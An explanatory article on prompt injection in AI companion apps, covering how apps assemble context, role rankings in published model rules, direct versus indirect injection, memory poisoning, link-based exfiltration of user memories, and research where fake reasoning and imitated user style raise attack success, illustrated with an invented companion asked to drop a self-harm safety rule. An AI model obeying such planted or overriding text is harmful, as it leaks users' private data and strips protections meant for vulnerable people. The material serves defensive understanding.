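# Prompt injection in AI companion apps: how user, web page or memory text can override an app's instructions

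## What does the model behind a companion app read before it replies?

A companion app mainly offers ongoing conversation with an AI character that has a stable identity. Replika has been on the market since 2017; Character.AI, Nomi and Tolan are newer. People use these apps for friendship, romance, role-play or someone to talk to late at night. The character has a name, a manner of speaking and some memory of the user. Its replies are written by a language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation.

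Each time the user writes, the app assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it replies, and sends it to the model. The model itself keeps no record of earlier messages. If a companion asks how the user's job interview went, it is because the app put the interview back into the context.

The developer's rules, the user's messages and a stranger's web page all reach the model as text, and the model may follow instructions in any of them. This creates a security problem called prompt injection, in which text gets a model to follow instructions that the text's author had no authority to give. Who can attempt it depends on who can write or change each part of the context.

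### How an app assembles the context

Character.AI hosts characters that its users create. In *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese translation of a 2024 engineering post, Groeneveld lists what goes into each prompt: the characters involved, the type of chat, attributes of the user, pinned memories, the persona the user has adopted, the whole conversation history and any experiments the company is running. Character.AI was building billions of these prompts a day. Its software fills in a template, then trims the result to fit the model's length limit.

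Tolan, a voice companion from the start-up Portola, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026), the app rebuilds its context from scratch at every turn, using a summary of recent messages, a card describing the character, retrieved memories, guidance on tone and live signals from the app. Portola chose this design because people change the subject so often when they talk.

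A fault at Character.AI illustrates how much depends on the way an app assembles the model's input. To save money, the company stores the results of processing earlier text and reuses about 95% of that work for each new message. According to ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second*, a vendor's summary of a talk by a Character.AI engineer, a rewrite left the user's messages out of the stored material. The model was then continuing a run of the character's own lines, with almost nothing from the user in between. Replies were still coherent, and the automated tests passed. The engineers took three months to find the error, which they fixed with three lines of code.

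### The parts and their authors

App instructions are the text a developer writes to set the model's rules and behaviour, usually in a block called the system prompt. The app places this block before every user query. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) compares it to the program logic of ordinary software, with the model as a general-purpose engine that executes it. Only the developer can edit the system prompt, and users do not normally see it. Its wording can vary between messages. For example, a sample template in Groeneveld's post adds a request for short answers whenever the user is on audio.

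The model next reads the character definition, which describes the companion's personality, history and way of speaking. Who writes it varies widely between apps. At Tolan, an in-house science fiction writer drafts each character and a behavioural researcher refines it. On Nomi, the user defines most of the character. eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that users pick a relationship type and key traits, which they cannot change later, and can write a backstory. Character.AI and Chai, a rival app, rely on the public to write characters, so users there often talk to a character written by a stranger.

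These definitions can be long, though most are not. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) collected more than three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025. Creators could write a long description of up to 500 characters and a free-form definition of up to 32,000, roughly five thousand words. In the sample, 33% of the bots had a long description and only 4% had a definition. Most creators wrote a greeting and little else. The company has since given creators more room. AI Engineer's *Character.ai*, a conference organiser's profile of the company, describes Lorebook, a 2026 beta feature that lets creators attach world history, locations and backstories to a character.

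Replika's user profile holds the name, gender and other details that a user enters at sign-up. The user fills in fields that the company chose, and Replika's help pages show where to edit them.

Memories are harder to attribute, because software usually writes them. Tolan's app, for example, extracts things worth keeping from the conversation and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then takes the user's latest message, generates questions that might matter, such as "Who is the user married to?", and searches the store for the closest entries. In OpenAI's illustration, a user mentions being excited about a weekend trip, and the search finds a plan to camp in Yosemite with someone named Steven, which the reply can then mention. A nightly job deletes trivial entries, such as the fact that the user drank coffee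 that day, and resolves contradictions. By the time a memory reaches the model, software has selected, reworded and perhaps merged what the user typed.

Users can correct some of this. Replika lets them read and remove saved entries in its Memory tab, and they can also write their own memories, which the app uses alongside the automatic ones. But Replika describes its memory as layered, and only some layers appear in that tab. Others draw on patterns across the whole conversation history. The company recommends letting the system run automatically and deleting memories only when necessary. Blockchain.News reported in 2026 on a similar Character.AI feature, "Facts", which captures details about characters automatically and lets users add or edit entries.

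Companies have a commercial reason to store a lot. Portola reported that after it moved to GPT-5.1, recall failures fell by 30% and the share of users who came back the next day rose by more than 20%. Those are the company's own figures, and the new model also changed the characters' personalities. Companion apps also advertise their memory. Nomi's listing in Apple's App Store claims "human-level long term memory". But a false or planted entry can also last and may affect conversations long after the one that produced it.

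The conversation history contains messages from the user and the model, and the app selects which ones the model reads. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a chat exceeds the limit, Groeneveld's template drops the oldest messages first, and ZenML's summary adds that the company protects character definitions from being cut. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, documentation for developers who submit models to Chai, describes a much tighter version of the same policy, with a default context of 512 tokens, fewer than four hundred words. The prompt always keeps the character's persona, up to half of that space, but drops the creator's sample dialogue as the real conversation grows.

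The model did not write every line attributed to it in the chat history. On Character.AI, a person writes the greeting that appears as the character's opening words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the assistant did not generate.

The user's new message comes last. The user may not have written all of it, since people paste in emails, song lyrics and screenshots of arguments. Sometimes the companion writes without a new message from the user. Replika advertises check-ins that the app starts itself, and Nomi has an optional setting that lets a companion write while the user is away.

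### Text from outside the conversation

The parts described so far contain text from the app's developer, the character's author and the user. Web access and connected accounts add text from authors whom none of those people chose.

According to Replika's 2026 App Store listing, the app has internet access and integrations that "bring in context from the apps you already use". On video calls, the user can show the companion things through the camera. Nomi users can send photos, as well as links that the companion opens and discusses. Nomi also offers group chats with several companions, each of which carries memories between its private and group conversations. One companion's output therefore becomes part of another's input and may surface again in a private chat.

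Sesame goes furthest of the three, letting users connect its characters, which it calls personal agents, to Gmail and Google Calendar. According to Sesame (2026), an agent can then search and read mail, look up contacts, apply labels, draft and send messages, and create, update or delete calendar events. The company attaches the words "with your approval" to drafting and sending mail, but not to the calendar functions.

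Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in their inbox. The owner of a web page can change it even after the user has read it, and many pages also carry comments or reviews by other people. Sesame may turn conversation data into memories, though its Incognito Mode keeps that data, including context from connected apps, out of memory. With that mode off, a line from a stranger's email could be saved as a memory about the user and carried into later conversations.

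### Message roles

Developers usually send the context as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source. The common roles are "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for what the person typed, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies, and "tool" for results from programs such as a web browser or a mail search. OpenAI reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds, and uses "developer" for what its technical documentation says is normally considered the system prompt.

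A tool result reaches the model in several steps. The developer's instructions list the available tools, and the model writes a request to one of them, for instance to open a link. The app runs the request and appends the result as a new tool message. The model then runs again with the page in its context. This cycle can repeat before the user sees anything. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, a 2025 analysis of the custom chatbots that people build on ChatGPT, notes that a model decides when to call an outside service by interpreting the app's instructions, the description of the service and the user's query together.

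The *Model Spec* also ranks the roles: system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool results and text quoted inside any other message have no authority of their own. OpenAI trains its models to respect this order, but training does not enforce it the way an operating system enforces file permissions, so a model can still break it.

The labels are also reliable only if the app assigns them correctly. The *Model Spec* describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply. One of Groeneveld's sample templates labels every line of the chat history "user", whoever spoke it, and puts the speaker's name in front as ordinary text. Similarly, if an app pastes memories into the developer's message, a user's passing remark gains the developer's authority.

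### Wrappers

Many developers write the instructions and build the memory and the screens, then send the assembled text to another company's model. Programmers call this arrangement a wrapper. Tolan, for example, has more than 200,000 monthly users and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1. By contrast, Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, told Digital Trends that the company had trained an in-house model on its own data. Character.AI originally built its own models and shifted towards open-source ones in 2025. Replika combines its own models with third-party models and scripted dialogue. It also promises in its App Store listing that conversations are "not shared with any third parties", which can be true if it runs the third-party models on its own servers.

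The developer of a wrapper controls the text the app sends to the model and what the app does with the reply. The developer does not control the model's training and may not see the whole context, since OpenAI can insert system messages without the developer's knowledge. How closely the model follows the developer's rules therefore depends partly on the supplier. Portola found that GPT-5.1 followed its layered instructions more faithfully than earlier models had, and that prompts that had needed workarounds began to work as intended. A different model could also follow the same instructions less closely.

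### An example: Mira and Sam

Mira is an invented companion on an invented app, and Sam is the user. A small developer runs the app as a wrapper. Another user wrote Mira's character definition and published it for anyone to chat with. The app saves memories automatically and can open links, but Sam has not connected a mailbox. Sam's sister Ana is coming to dinner on Friday, and Sam has just shared a recipe page. In shortened form, this is the context for Mira's next reply:

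| Part | Role | Who wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| App instructions | system | The developer | Play the character described below. Safety rule: if the user talks about suicide or self-harm, leave the role-play and give the number of a crisis line. |
| Character definition | system | Another user | Mira is a retired ship's cook, warm and a little sarcastic. She has opinions about soup. |
| User profile | system | Sam | Name: Sam. Language: English. |
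| Retrieved memories | system | The app's software, from Sam's earlier remarks | 1. Sam is allergic to peanuts. 2. Sam's sister Ana is getting married in June. 3. Sam has panic attacks and has not told anyone at work. |
| Conversation history | user and assistant | Sam and the model | Sam is nervous about cooking for Ana. Mira suggested a dish that Sam can make the day before. |
| Fetched page | tool | A food blogger and the blog's readers | Cold noodles with tahini sauce, serves four. A reader's comment: peanut butter works just as well. |
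| New message | user | Sam | Could I make this for Friday? Should I change anything? |

A good reply tells Sam the noodles are fine but warns against the reader's tip about peanut butter. To write it, the model has to combine the first memory, the earlier conversation, the page and the question. An app that kept the page away from the memories would be safer but would miss the allergy. The app retrieved the third memory, which has nothing to do with noodles, because Sam had mentioned being nervous. As a result, the context contains both a fact that Sam has kept from everyone at work and text from a stranger's website.

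## What counts as prompt injection, and what does not?

Text in a model's context is a prompt injection if the model acts on it as an instruction even though its author has no authority over the matter it concerns. If the model reads the text but does not act on it, the injection attempt has failed.

A source's authority is hard to judge because it depends on the subject. When Sam asks Mira about a recipe, Mira can follow the food blogger's page on how long to soak the noodles, but the page has no authority over what Mira does with Sam's memories. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, applies the same limit even to sources that an app has marked as trusted. Their authority extends only as far as the user's task and the app's policy.

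*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents with long-term memory, distinguishes authority to supply information from authority to set rules. In the paper's example, an expense record names the firm that should receive a reimbursement, and an imported note tells the agent to name a different firm in future summaries. The note's writer may have been allowed to add information to the file, but not to decide who gets paid.

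Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, give a formal version. They write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is other material, such as web pages, tool results and memories. The model should follow instructions in s and u and treat d as data. An attacker places some text x in u or d, hoping for a reply R that achieves an objective O against the app's policy. Replies vary from one run to the next, so success is a probability, and the attacker looks for the x that makes it as large as possible:

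sup over x of Pr[Judge(R, O) = true]

Judge is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether the reply achieved the objective.

This formula does not quite fit companion apps. Another user wrote Mira's character definition, but the app puts it in the system prompt, so it is part of s, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Under the three-part definition, it does not matter where the text appears in the prompt. The character's author has the authority to make Mira sarcastic but not to cancel the developer's safety rule.

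Damianakis and Psounis also summarise how several model vendors rank the parts of the context. The order largely matches the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, with tool results and quoted text at the bottom, though the vendors disagree about the model's own earlier replies. In the summary, settings that the user chooses have the same authority as the user's messages, while memories that software extracts automatically have none. The memory of Sam's peanut allergy is one of these extracted memories, so Mira should treat it as a fact about Sam, not as an instruction.

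### Where the idea came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, failed at a simple translation task. Goodside asked it to translate text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

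The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). SQL injection works when a program inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, so a visitor who types code instead of a name can delete a table. Developers were building GPT-3 apps in the same way, by joining their instructions to whatever the user typed. Sending the command and the input separately reliably prevents SQL injection. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing designs.

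Users soon attacked a live product, a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. They got it to recite its original instructions (prompt leaking) and to threaten to overthrow the president (goal hijacking). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes these as the two classic forms of direct injection.

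In these early cases the attacker was the person writing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, examined attacks by third parties. Chatbots were starting to read web pages and email, so an attacker could plant instructions where a model was likely to find them. They called this indirect prompt injection. Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions there that the user could not see. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, describes a demonstration in which hidden text gave Bing Chat the secret aim of learning the user's name and passing it to the attacker through a link. Greshake and colleagues also listed attacks that use emails, images, text that users copy and paste themselves, and short instructions that make the model fetch longer ones.

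A prompt injection need not be malicious. A job seeker's hidden line to screening software is an injection if it works, because applicants have no authority over how an employer ranks them. In an early search of the web and its own collections of scam pages and email, Kaspersky's research site Securelist found just under a thousand pages with typical injection phrases. The injections among them came mostly from job seekers, advertisers, people protesting against AI and people baiting suspected bots. Securelist found none that served a malicious purpose in spam or on scam pages. Malicious injections have since become more common on the web, rising 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 according to a Google measurement cited by Damianakis and Psounis.

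### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person in the chat types the injected text, while in indirect injection it arrives in material from elsewhere, such as a web page. A direct attacker sees each reply and can keep trying. An indirect attacker often cannot see the replies and has to find a way to get the result back, but does not need an account on the app or any contact with the victim.

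Pasted text is hard to classify because Sam puts it in the chat but someone else wrote it. Damianakis and Psounis classify injections by where they appear, so they count any injection in the user's message as direct, even though their ranking gives quoted text no authority. For a companion app, classifying by author is more useful. A command in a pasted message is then indirect, as is one that a stranger wrote into a character definition.

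### Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and ordinary hacking

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its maker trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method, which is overriding the instructions of an app or a user. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the shop set the rule, not the model's maker. If someone coaxes forbidden content out of a bare model, with no app around it, that is only a jailbreak, since it overrides no one's instructions. A user who talks Mira out of the developer's rules to get directions for making a weapon has done both.

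Training-data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, when an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from. The change becomes part of the model, whichever app uses it. An injection doesn't change the model and works only while the text is in the context. Greshake and colleagues point out that injection also requires less skill and money than attacks that tamper with the model, and almost no knowledge of the model. Memory poisoning, despite its name, is more like injection because it changes text that the app has stored and can delete.

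Ordinary hacking exploits software or stolen passwords and doesn't depend on a model following instructions. Someone who downloads a database of chats that a company left open to the internet, for example, has not injected a prompt. An attack can combine the two. An intruder who breaks into the developer's server and rewrites Mira's system prompt has hacked the server, and the new prompt is an injection once the model follows it.

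In a borderline case from August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to download and unpack an archive and then run code that loaded a malicious file from the archive without Claude detecting it. Willison at first treated this as prompt injection. A reader objected that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed, calling it a "confused environment attack" instead.

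### Can users inject their own chats?

Security researchers and companies disagree about whether a user who attacks their own session is injecting a prompt or only attempting a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page for the general public, limits the term to attacks by a third party, "not the user nor the AI". It compares injection to phishing, since a stranger tricks the AI into doing something the user did not ask for. By that definition, the messages Sam writes to Mira cannot be prompt injections.

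*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) keeps the name "direct prompt injection" but groups it with jailbreaking rather than with indirect injection. In direct injection, the logged-in user is entitled to give commands, but this particular command conflicts with higher-priority rules. In indirect injection, the command comes from a source such as a web page, which has no right to command the model at all. An app can therefore refuse every command from a web page, but it can't refuse every command from its users.

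OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, defines the term much more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's August 2026 list includes input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Early use of the term supports this broader definition, because Goodside's original examples were direct injections.

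Willison's position falls between the two. Willison (2024) complained that people used "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, and a year later, in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), blamed the name, because people who had never heard of SQL injection assumed it meant giving a chatbot a bad prompt. But Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether an app has joined trusted and untrusted text. An app that attaches a user's message to a developer's prompt meets that test. Schulhoff (2024) long regarded jailbreaking as a subset of injection, but concluded after a conversation on X that the two were separate problems (*Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*).

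There is also a technical reason to group attacks by users with attacks by third parties. In its work on training models to rank instructions, OpenAI traced disallowed requests, attempts to extract private information and injections in web content to the same cause: the model may follow the wrong instruction.

The broader meaning works better for companion apps. Mira's safety rule is meant to protect Sam, including from Sam's own requests at a bad moment. Willison argued in 2023 that little harm follows if an app shows its output only to the person who typed the attack, which is true of a translation app but not of Mira. If the model's maker never trained it to behave as the rule requires, then under the narrow definition a user who gets round the rule has committed neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection.

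The broader meaning makes statistics harder to interpret, since one count may include both bored users testing a character and thieves reading someone's mail. OWASP checked its list against 7,714 recorded incidents, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. Based on those incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, though practitioners voted it first. OWASP attributes the low incident ranking to companies' hard work to prevent prompt injection. Counting only third-party attacks could not have raised the number of incidents.

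### Five cases with Mira

Sam finds Mira too gentle and asks for blunter answers. This is an ordinary request because the app instructions do not fix Mira's tone, and a user may adjust it within the developer's limits. Mira should comply, even though the character definition describes Mira as "warm".

Sam then tells Mira to drop the safety rule about suicide and self-harm. If Mira does so, that is a direct injection, whether Sam phrases the request as an order, a game or a message from the developer, and even if Sam has a sympathetic reason, such as finding the crisis-line message cold. If the model's maker has also trained the model to offer help in such conversations, Sam has jailbroken it as well.

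Next, Sam pastes in a message from a friend and asks what the friend meant. The message includes a command for any AI that reads it to list everything Sam has said about the friend. If Mira produces the list, the friend has carried out an indirect injection, because Sam asked only for an interpretation. Sam could instead ask Mira to do what the message says. Mira could then follow a request for a poem, but not a request to drop the safety rule, because Sam doesn't have the authority to drop it either. Sam may also paste the message without quotation marks or any explanation, and then Mira has to guess where Sam's own words end.

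If the recipe page wrongly states that tahini contains peanuts and Mira warns Sam off the noodles, the page has misinformed Mira but has not injected a prompt, because Mira was still doing what Sam wanted, using false information. OWASP lists misinformation as a separate risk. However, a false statement can also work as an instruction. For example, a page could falsely state that the developer has withdrawn the safety rule. If Mira stops applying the rule as a result, that is prompt injection. Wang and colleagues tested attacks of this sort, including some planted rules written as conventions in ordinary business documents.

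Finally, Mira might drop her ship's cook persona and start talking like a help desk with no attacker involved. Greshake and colleagues note that Bing Chat produced unsettling replies soon after its launch without any adversarial prompting. A long chat or a fault in the app can have a similar effect, so a developer would waste time looking for an attacker in these cases.

### What attackers want

The same technique can serve quite different aims. In the table, the last column assumes that the model follows the planted text.

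| Goal | Likely attacker | Who is harmed | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a rule | The user, a character's author or the owner of a web page | The developer, and the user if the rule protected them | Any text the model reads: a message, a character definition or a page |
| Reveal hidden prompts | A curious user or a competitor | The developer, or the author of a private character definition | A chat with the companion, including sight of its replies |
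| Reveal memories | Someone using the user's phone or account | The user, and anyone the memories describe | A message in a chat where the app retrieves those memories, and sight of the reply |
| Expose logs | A user or an outsider | Everyone whose stored chats the model can reach | Text read by a model that has access to the logs, and sight of what it writes |
| Send data out | The owner of a web page or the sender of an email | The user and their contacts | Text the model reads, and an address to which the app will send data |
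| Change future behaviour | The owner of a web page, the sender of an email or anyone else whose text the app may save | The user, in later conversations | Text that the app stores as a memory and retrieves later |

A companion normally reads only one user's conversation, so prompt injection cannot expose other people's chat logs unless the developer has given a model access to them, for example to help staff search for complaints. Most other ways of getting at logs are ordinary hacking rather than prompt injection.

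To send data out, the attacker needs what OpenAI calls a source and a sink. The source is something the attacker writes to influence the model, such as a web page. The sink is a capability the app provides that becomes dangerous if an attacker controls it, such as following a link or sending a message. Willison's "lethal trifecta" adds a third requirement, private data, to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft.

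Prompt injection can also harm people who don't use the app. Wang and colleagues include outsiders among the possible victims of an attack on an agent's memory, and Mira's memories include Ana's wedding plans as well as Sam's panic attacks.

One attack can pursue several of these goals. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used a web page to make Claude, Anthropic's assistant, reveal facts from its memories of a user and send them out through a series of links. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude's page-reading tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

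## Why must untrusted text be treated differently from app instructions?

A language model has no separate place for rules, so a command in a reader's comment on the recipe page can affect Mira in the same way as a rule from the developer, unless the app or the model's maker gives the page a different status.

### One sequence of tokens

The list of messages with role labels exists only on the app's side. Before the model runs, software flattens the list into a single sequence of tokens and inserts special marker tokens where each message begins and ends. It then replaces every token with a list of numbers, and the model uses these to calculate a probability for each possible next token:

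P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

The safety rule, the memory of Sam's panic attacks, the reader's comment and the role markers are all to the right of the bar, and the formula has no separate input for rules. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

In a conventional model, the word "soup" starts out as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's website. The model has to infer how to treat the word from the surrounding tokens, including the markers that separate app instructions from other text. Training gives the model only a tendency to follow these markers, and different wording can change that tendency.

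Roles were originally a formatting aid. An early model given the question "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?", so people began to write "User:" and "Assistant:" in their prompts to show that they wanted an answer. Model makers later replaced these words with marker tokens that software inserts and users cannot control. Roles became a security measure only after that change.

An outsider who can't produce the real markers can still imitate them. Quotation marks, headings and speakers' names are ordinary text, so if an app identifies speakers by typed names, as one of Character.AI's sample templates does, anyone can write those labels.

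### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers fix SQL injection with parameterised queries. On a recipe site that lets visitors search by title, for example, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the title, and sends the visitor's words separately. The database only compares those words with its stored titles and never runs them as code.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads developers. A database handles instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which text is data,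 adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

A developer can send the instructions and a web page in separate fields, but the model receives both in the same sequence. The page has to be there for Mira to use it. Unlike a database, which can compare two titles without understanding either, Mira is useful only if the page's meaning affects the reply. The reader's tip about peanut butter, for example, should change what Mira tells Sam. But once a stranger's words can change the reply, nothing in the model's calculation limits them to changes Sam would want.

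SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them against it. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the attack is now rare. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, but doubts that it will lead to an equally complete fix.

### The confused deputy

The NCSC post recommends thinking of a language model as a confused deputy. In computer security, this is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, an office print service may be able to read every file on a computer. A user without permission to open a colleague's salary letter could then read it by asking the service to print it. The usual remedy is for the service to check whether the user has permission to open a file before printing it.

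Mira is in a similar position to the print service. The app can retrieve Sam's memories and open links, but the food blogger's readers can't do either. If a reader writes a comment that gets the model to put a memory into a link, that reader has used Mira's access.

The print service knows which user sent each request. A language model receives the comment as part of its input sequence and has to infer whether it contains a request and who made it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers can reduce how often a model gets this wrong and limit the consequences, but if an app can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

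### Permission to inform and permission to set rules

Untrusted text is often useful, so an app can't simply discard it. The model has to distinguish permission to supply information from permission to set rules, as Wang and colleagues do.

Grammar does not reliably show whether text works as an instruction or as information. A false statement that the developer has withdrawn the safety rule can work as an instruction, while the command "Soak the noodles for ten minutes" on a recipe page only explains how to make the dish.

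Information can properly change what Mira does when it serves a goal already set by someone with authority, as the peanut allergy does when Sam asks about the recipe. A note telling Mira to recommend one brand of tahini in every future conversation serves no goal of Sam's or the developer's. Models often fail to make this distinction. When Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, planted rules that had entered an agent's memory from outside material redirected between 59% and 76% of later decisions. The agents were doing office work, and the rates exclude cases in which the agent never stored the rule.

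### The ranking in published model rules

Model makers have written this distinction into the rules they publish for their models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has six levels of authority:

1. **Root:** rules that no one can override in a conversation, even through OpenAI's own system messages.
2. **System:** other rules set by OpenAI, which can vary with the product or the user's age.
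3. **Developer:** the app's instructions.
4. **User:** the person's own messages.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context can change without an explicit request. Asking for a realistic pirate, for instance, lifts the default against swearing.
6. **No authority:** tool results, the model's earlier replies, quoted text, images and attached files.

When two instructions conflict, the one from the higher level prevails, or the later one if both are from the same level. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this order in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

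Unquoted instructions can give authority to quoted text. In one *Model Spec* example, a shop's developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to follow them only on style. The preferences tell the model to close with a certain phrase and to give the customer any shipping discount they want. The model should use the phrase but refuse free shipping.

Users can also give a tool result authority without saying so. A programmer who asks for a new feature normally expects the model to follow the instructions file in the project folder, whereas a random web page deserves no trust. OpenAI wants models to follow instructions in tool results when the user clearly intended them and the risk is low, ignore unrelated ones, and ask first when the user might have intended them but they could do serious damage.

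Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on fixed levels. It gives the name "principals" to the parties that Anthropic's model Claude works for, which are Anthropic itself, "operators" (the developers who build on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains a command, Claude should not treat the command as the user's own. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agree that their models do not have to obey a command on the recipe page.

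### The ranking applied to Mira

Mira's app puts the developer's rules, the character definition, the user profile and the memories in one block with the role "system". In OpenAI's terms, this is a developer message, so all its unquoted text has developer authority. The table compares this with the authority each part should have.

| Part of the context | Authority as the app sends it | Authority it should have |
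|---|---|---|
| App instructions | Developer | Developer |
| Character definition | Developer | Personality, history and way of speaking only |
| User profile | Developer | User |
| Retrieved memories | Developer | None; they are facts about Sam |
| Sam's earlier messages | User | User, except for anything Sam pasted |
| Mira's earlier replies | None | None |
| Fetched page | None | None; it is information about a recipe |
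| Sam's new message | User | User |

Three of the eight parts have more authority than they should, even though no one has attacked the app. The developer could correct this by putting those parts in quotation marks and stating what each may control, as in the shop example. If the model followed those limits, the character definition would control how Mira talks, but a line in it about ignoring the safety rule would have no effect.

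The *Model Spec* warns models against lower-ranking text that tries to confuse them into playing a different persona. But in a companion app, unlike a shop's chatbot, changing the persona is often a feature. Sam can reasonably ask Mira to become a lighthouse keeper, or to be colder and more sarcastic. Asking for a character to whom no rules apply is also a request about persona, but it tries to change the developer's rules. The model has to grant the first kind of request and refuse the second, even when one sentence contains both.

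Mira's author is a stranger to Sam, who may never have seen the definition. Sam accepted a personality by choosing Mira, but it's unclear which behaviors that covers. If the author made Mira nosy, she may ask where Sam works, and the definition doesn't show whether the author wanted a livelier character or personal details about the people who chat with her. Some traits also conflict with rules above the developer's level. A jealous companion might press Sam to stop seeing friends, but according to OpenAI, a root-level section added in October 2025 discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if a person sees the assistant as a companion. On an OpenAI model, neither Mira's author nor the developer has the authority to override that section.

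Role-play also makes it harder for the model to spot suspicious instructions by comparing them with the real world. In another *Model Spec* example, a company's internal web page tells a model to switch off two-factor authentication, a second check at login. The model should notice that no sensible IT department would want this and ask the user before doing anything. But Mira's developer has told the model to write as though she had been a ship's cook, which she never was, so it can't reject a statement just because it is false. If Sam's story includes a captain who abolishes all rules aboard, Mira should obey the captain in the story, but the model should still follow the developer's safety rule outside it.

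### Could a better model work out who is speaking?

A careful person who read Mira's whole context could usually tell Sam's words from a stranger's. If a better model could do the same, the lack of a built-in boundary would matter much less. Newer models resist some attacks better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported improved resistance to direct injection in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026.

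In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined how models tell roles apart. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reply and its private reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the numbers inside the model. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the markers changed those numbers.

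Next they applied the classifier to 200 real conversations in each of four models. They relabelled what users had written as tool results, which is roughly what happens when a web page imitates a user. The classifier still gave this text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being a user's, depending on the model, and never more than 20% of being a tool result. It should have rated the text as a tool result if the markers had controlled how the models represented it. This qualifies the NCSC's argument slightly, because the models did represent who was speaking, but they relied mainly on style, which an attacker can copy.

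Ye and colleagues then checked whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts, an agent summarised a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied, and some versions said that the user had written it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the classifier rated the command least like user text, and in 70% where it rated the command most like user text.

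In another experiment, the researchers added fake reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to 313 harmful requests. Six models from 2025 had failed on at most 4% of these requests when they were plain or used standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, the three GPT-5 models failed on 17% to 52%, and the other three on more than 80%. Absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). Rewording the same arguments in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

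Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections largely by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking where text came from, which leaves them vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. A model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also treat the user's own requests that way. Similarly, a companion app trained to treat every change of persona as an attack would do so even when the user asked for the change.

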